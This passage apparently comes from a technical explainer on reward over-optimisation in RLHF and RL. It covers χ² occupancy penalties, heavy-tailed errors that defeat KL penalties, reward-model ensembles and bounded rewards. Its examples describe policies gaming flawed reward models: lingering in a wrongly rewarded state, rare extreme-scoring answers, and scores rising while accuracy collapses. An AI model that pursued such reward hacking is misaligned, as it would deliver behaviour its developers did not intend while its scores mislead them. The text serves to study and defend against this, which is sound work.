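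They therefore penalise differences in how often the two policies visit each state and action. They also replace the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which penalises behaviour that is rare under the reference policy much more heavily. If a policy spends all its time on something that makes up a share q of the reference policy's behaviour, the KL divergence is log(1/q) and the χ² divergence is 1/q − 1. For q = 1%, the KL divergence is 4.6 and the χ² divergence is 99. For q = one in a million, the KL divergence triples to 13.8, while the χ² divergence rises to almost a million.

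The penalty comes with a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. Measure each gain over the reference policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. Then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)]

With ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and χ² = 5, the true gain is at least 0.8. With the same ρ and proxy gain but χ² = 99, the lower bound is negative, so the policy may be worse than the reference. The formula also sets the penalty's weight to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²), so the weight falls as the correlation gets stronger.

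The table gives the median true return over five runs, using each method's best penalty weight. Traffic and insulin returns are in thousands, and higher is better throughout.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
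| Proxy, χ² penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Of the two penalties shown, the one based on visited states and actions did better in every column. It recovered most of the possible improvement in the insulin task but only a small part in the pandemic task. For the language model, the two ways of measuring behaviour coincide because each answer counts as a single action. The χ² penalty gave the language model a gold score of 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, a difference smaller than the spread between runs.

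A developer would find these results hard to reproduce on a new task. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best weights using the true reward, and calculating the recommended weight requires ρ, which also depends on the true reward. Estimating visit frequencies requires another neural network, which can introduce errors. The guarantee also doesn't cover behaviour that the reference policy never produces, even if that behaviour would be much better.

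### When a KL penalty permits arbitrarily large errors

Using a KL penalty assumes that a policy can't get a very high score without moving far from the reference policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this assumption fails when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential function.

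For example, let the reference policy produce answers whose error exceeds t with probability 1/t². An error above 100 then occurs once in 10,000 answers. A new policy could behave like the reference 99% of the time and produce such an answer the other 1% of the time. Errors above 100 average 200 under this distribution, so the new policy raises the average score by about 2, with a KL divergence of only about 0.04. A policy that produced errors above 10,000 in just one answer in 10,000 would achieve the same gain with a divergence of about 0.0008. With ever more extreme errors, a policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence, while nearly all its answers are no better than before.

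Light-tailed errors don't allow this. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 2 requires a KL divergence of at least 2. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without bound if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. They acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of quality. For instance, a reward model that overvalues length makes larger errors on longer answers.

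They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extremely high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of about 13, which is a small gain for that much divergence. These results are reassuring about those two models but do not rule out heavy tails in others. Even with heavy-tailed errors, the theorem shows only that the policies it describes exist, not that training will find them.

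### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

A developer can also train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes ensembles as a common way to estimate uncertainty and reduce over-optimisation. The result depends on how the program combines the models' scores. Suppose three models score D at 0.8, 0.1 and −0.2, and are otherwise correct. If the program uses the average, about 0.23, staying in D earns about 2.3, still more than the 0.9 for the direct route. If it uses the lowest score, staying in D earns −2 and the agent goes to G.

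Such a pessimistic score catches errors that differ between models. Errors are likely to differ when they come from random initial values or from having few examples of a state. The score misses errors that the models share. If D looks like the goal in the camera images, all three models may score it 0.8, and their agreement will make the score seem reliable. Models trained on the same comparisons also learn the same annotator mistakes.

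Pessimism can undervalue a good state that is unfamiliar. If the data contain few successful runs, the models may disagree about G, and the lowest score could make reaching the goal look worthless. Aouad and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Zhu and colleagues in which a policy trained on the ordinary estimate of the reward can fail while one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the relevant behaviour. They also cite a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

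Using disagreement to choose which clips people label has not always helped, either. Christiano and colleagues found that it made performance worse on some tasks, and Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than choosing at random.

### Bounded scores

The remaining safeguard changes the score itself. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes a method called Preference As Reward, which compares each new answer y with several reference answers to the same prompt:

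reward = average over reference answers of σ(m(y) − m(reference answer))

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry model, so the reward is the average probability, according to m, that a person would prefer the new answer. It always lies between 0 and 1. With a single reference answer that scores 0, a score of 2 gives a reward of 0.88 and a score of 5 gives 0.993. Raising the score from 5 to 30 adds less than 0.007. In the verifier experiments described earlier, the average score rose from below 5 to above 30 while accuracy collapsed. With this transformation, the model would have gained almost no reward by continuing to raise its score.

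The transformation also removes the advantage of the heavy-tailed strategy. Suppose one policy scores 1,000 on 1% of its answers and 0 on the rest, while another scores 2 on every answer. The first policy has the higher average raw score, 10 compared with 2. After the transformation, the second has the higher average, 0.88 compared with about 0.505. This works only if the program bounds each answer's score. Kwa and colleagues show that bounding only the policy's average score does not solve the problem, because rare extreme errors can still bring the average close to its limit with almost no KL divergence.

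The transformation can't correct a wrong ranking. If m scores a persuasive wrong answer at 4 and a correct one at 2, their rewards against a reference score of 0 are 0.98 and 0.88, and training still favours the wrong answer. GRPO can also weaken the transformation's effect, because dividing by the rewards' standard deviation enlarges small differences again. For four answers with scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8, the bounded rewards differ by less than 0.007, but the top answer still gets an advantage of 0.91, compared with 1.34 from the raw scores.

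In a task with many steps, bounding each step's reward does not stop an agent from accumulating more reward by putting off the finish. In the four-state example, σ turns the score of 0.8 at D into 0.69, so staying there returns 6.9, while the direct route returns about 1.28. Even a state with a score of 0 now gives a reward of 0.5 on every step, so an agent that avoids D still earns more by never finishing.
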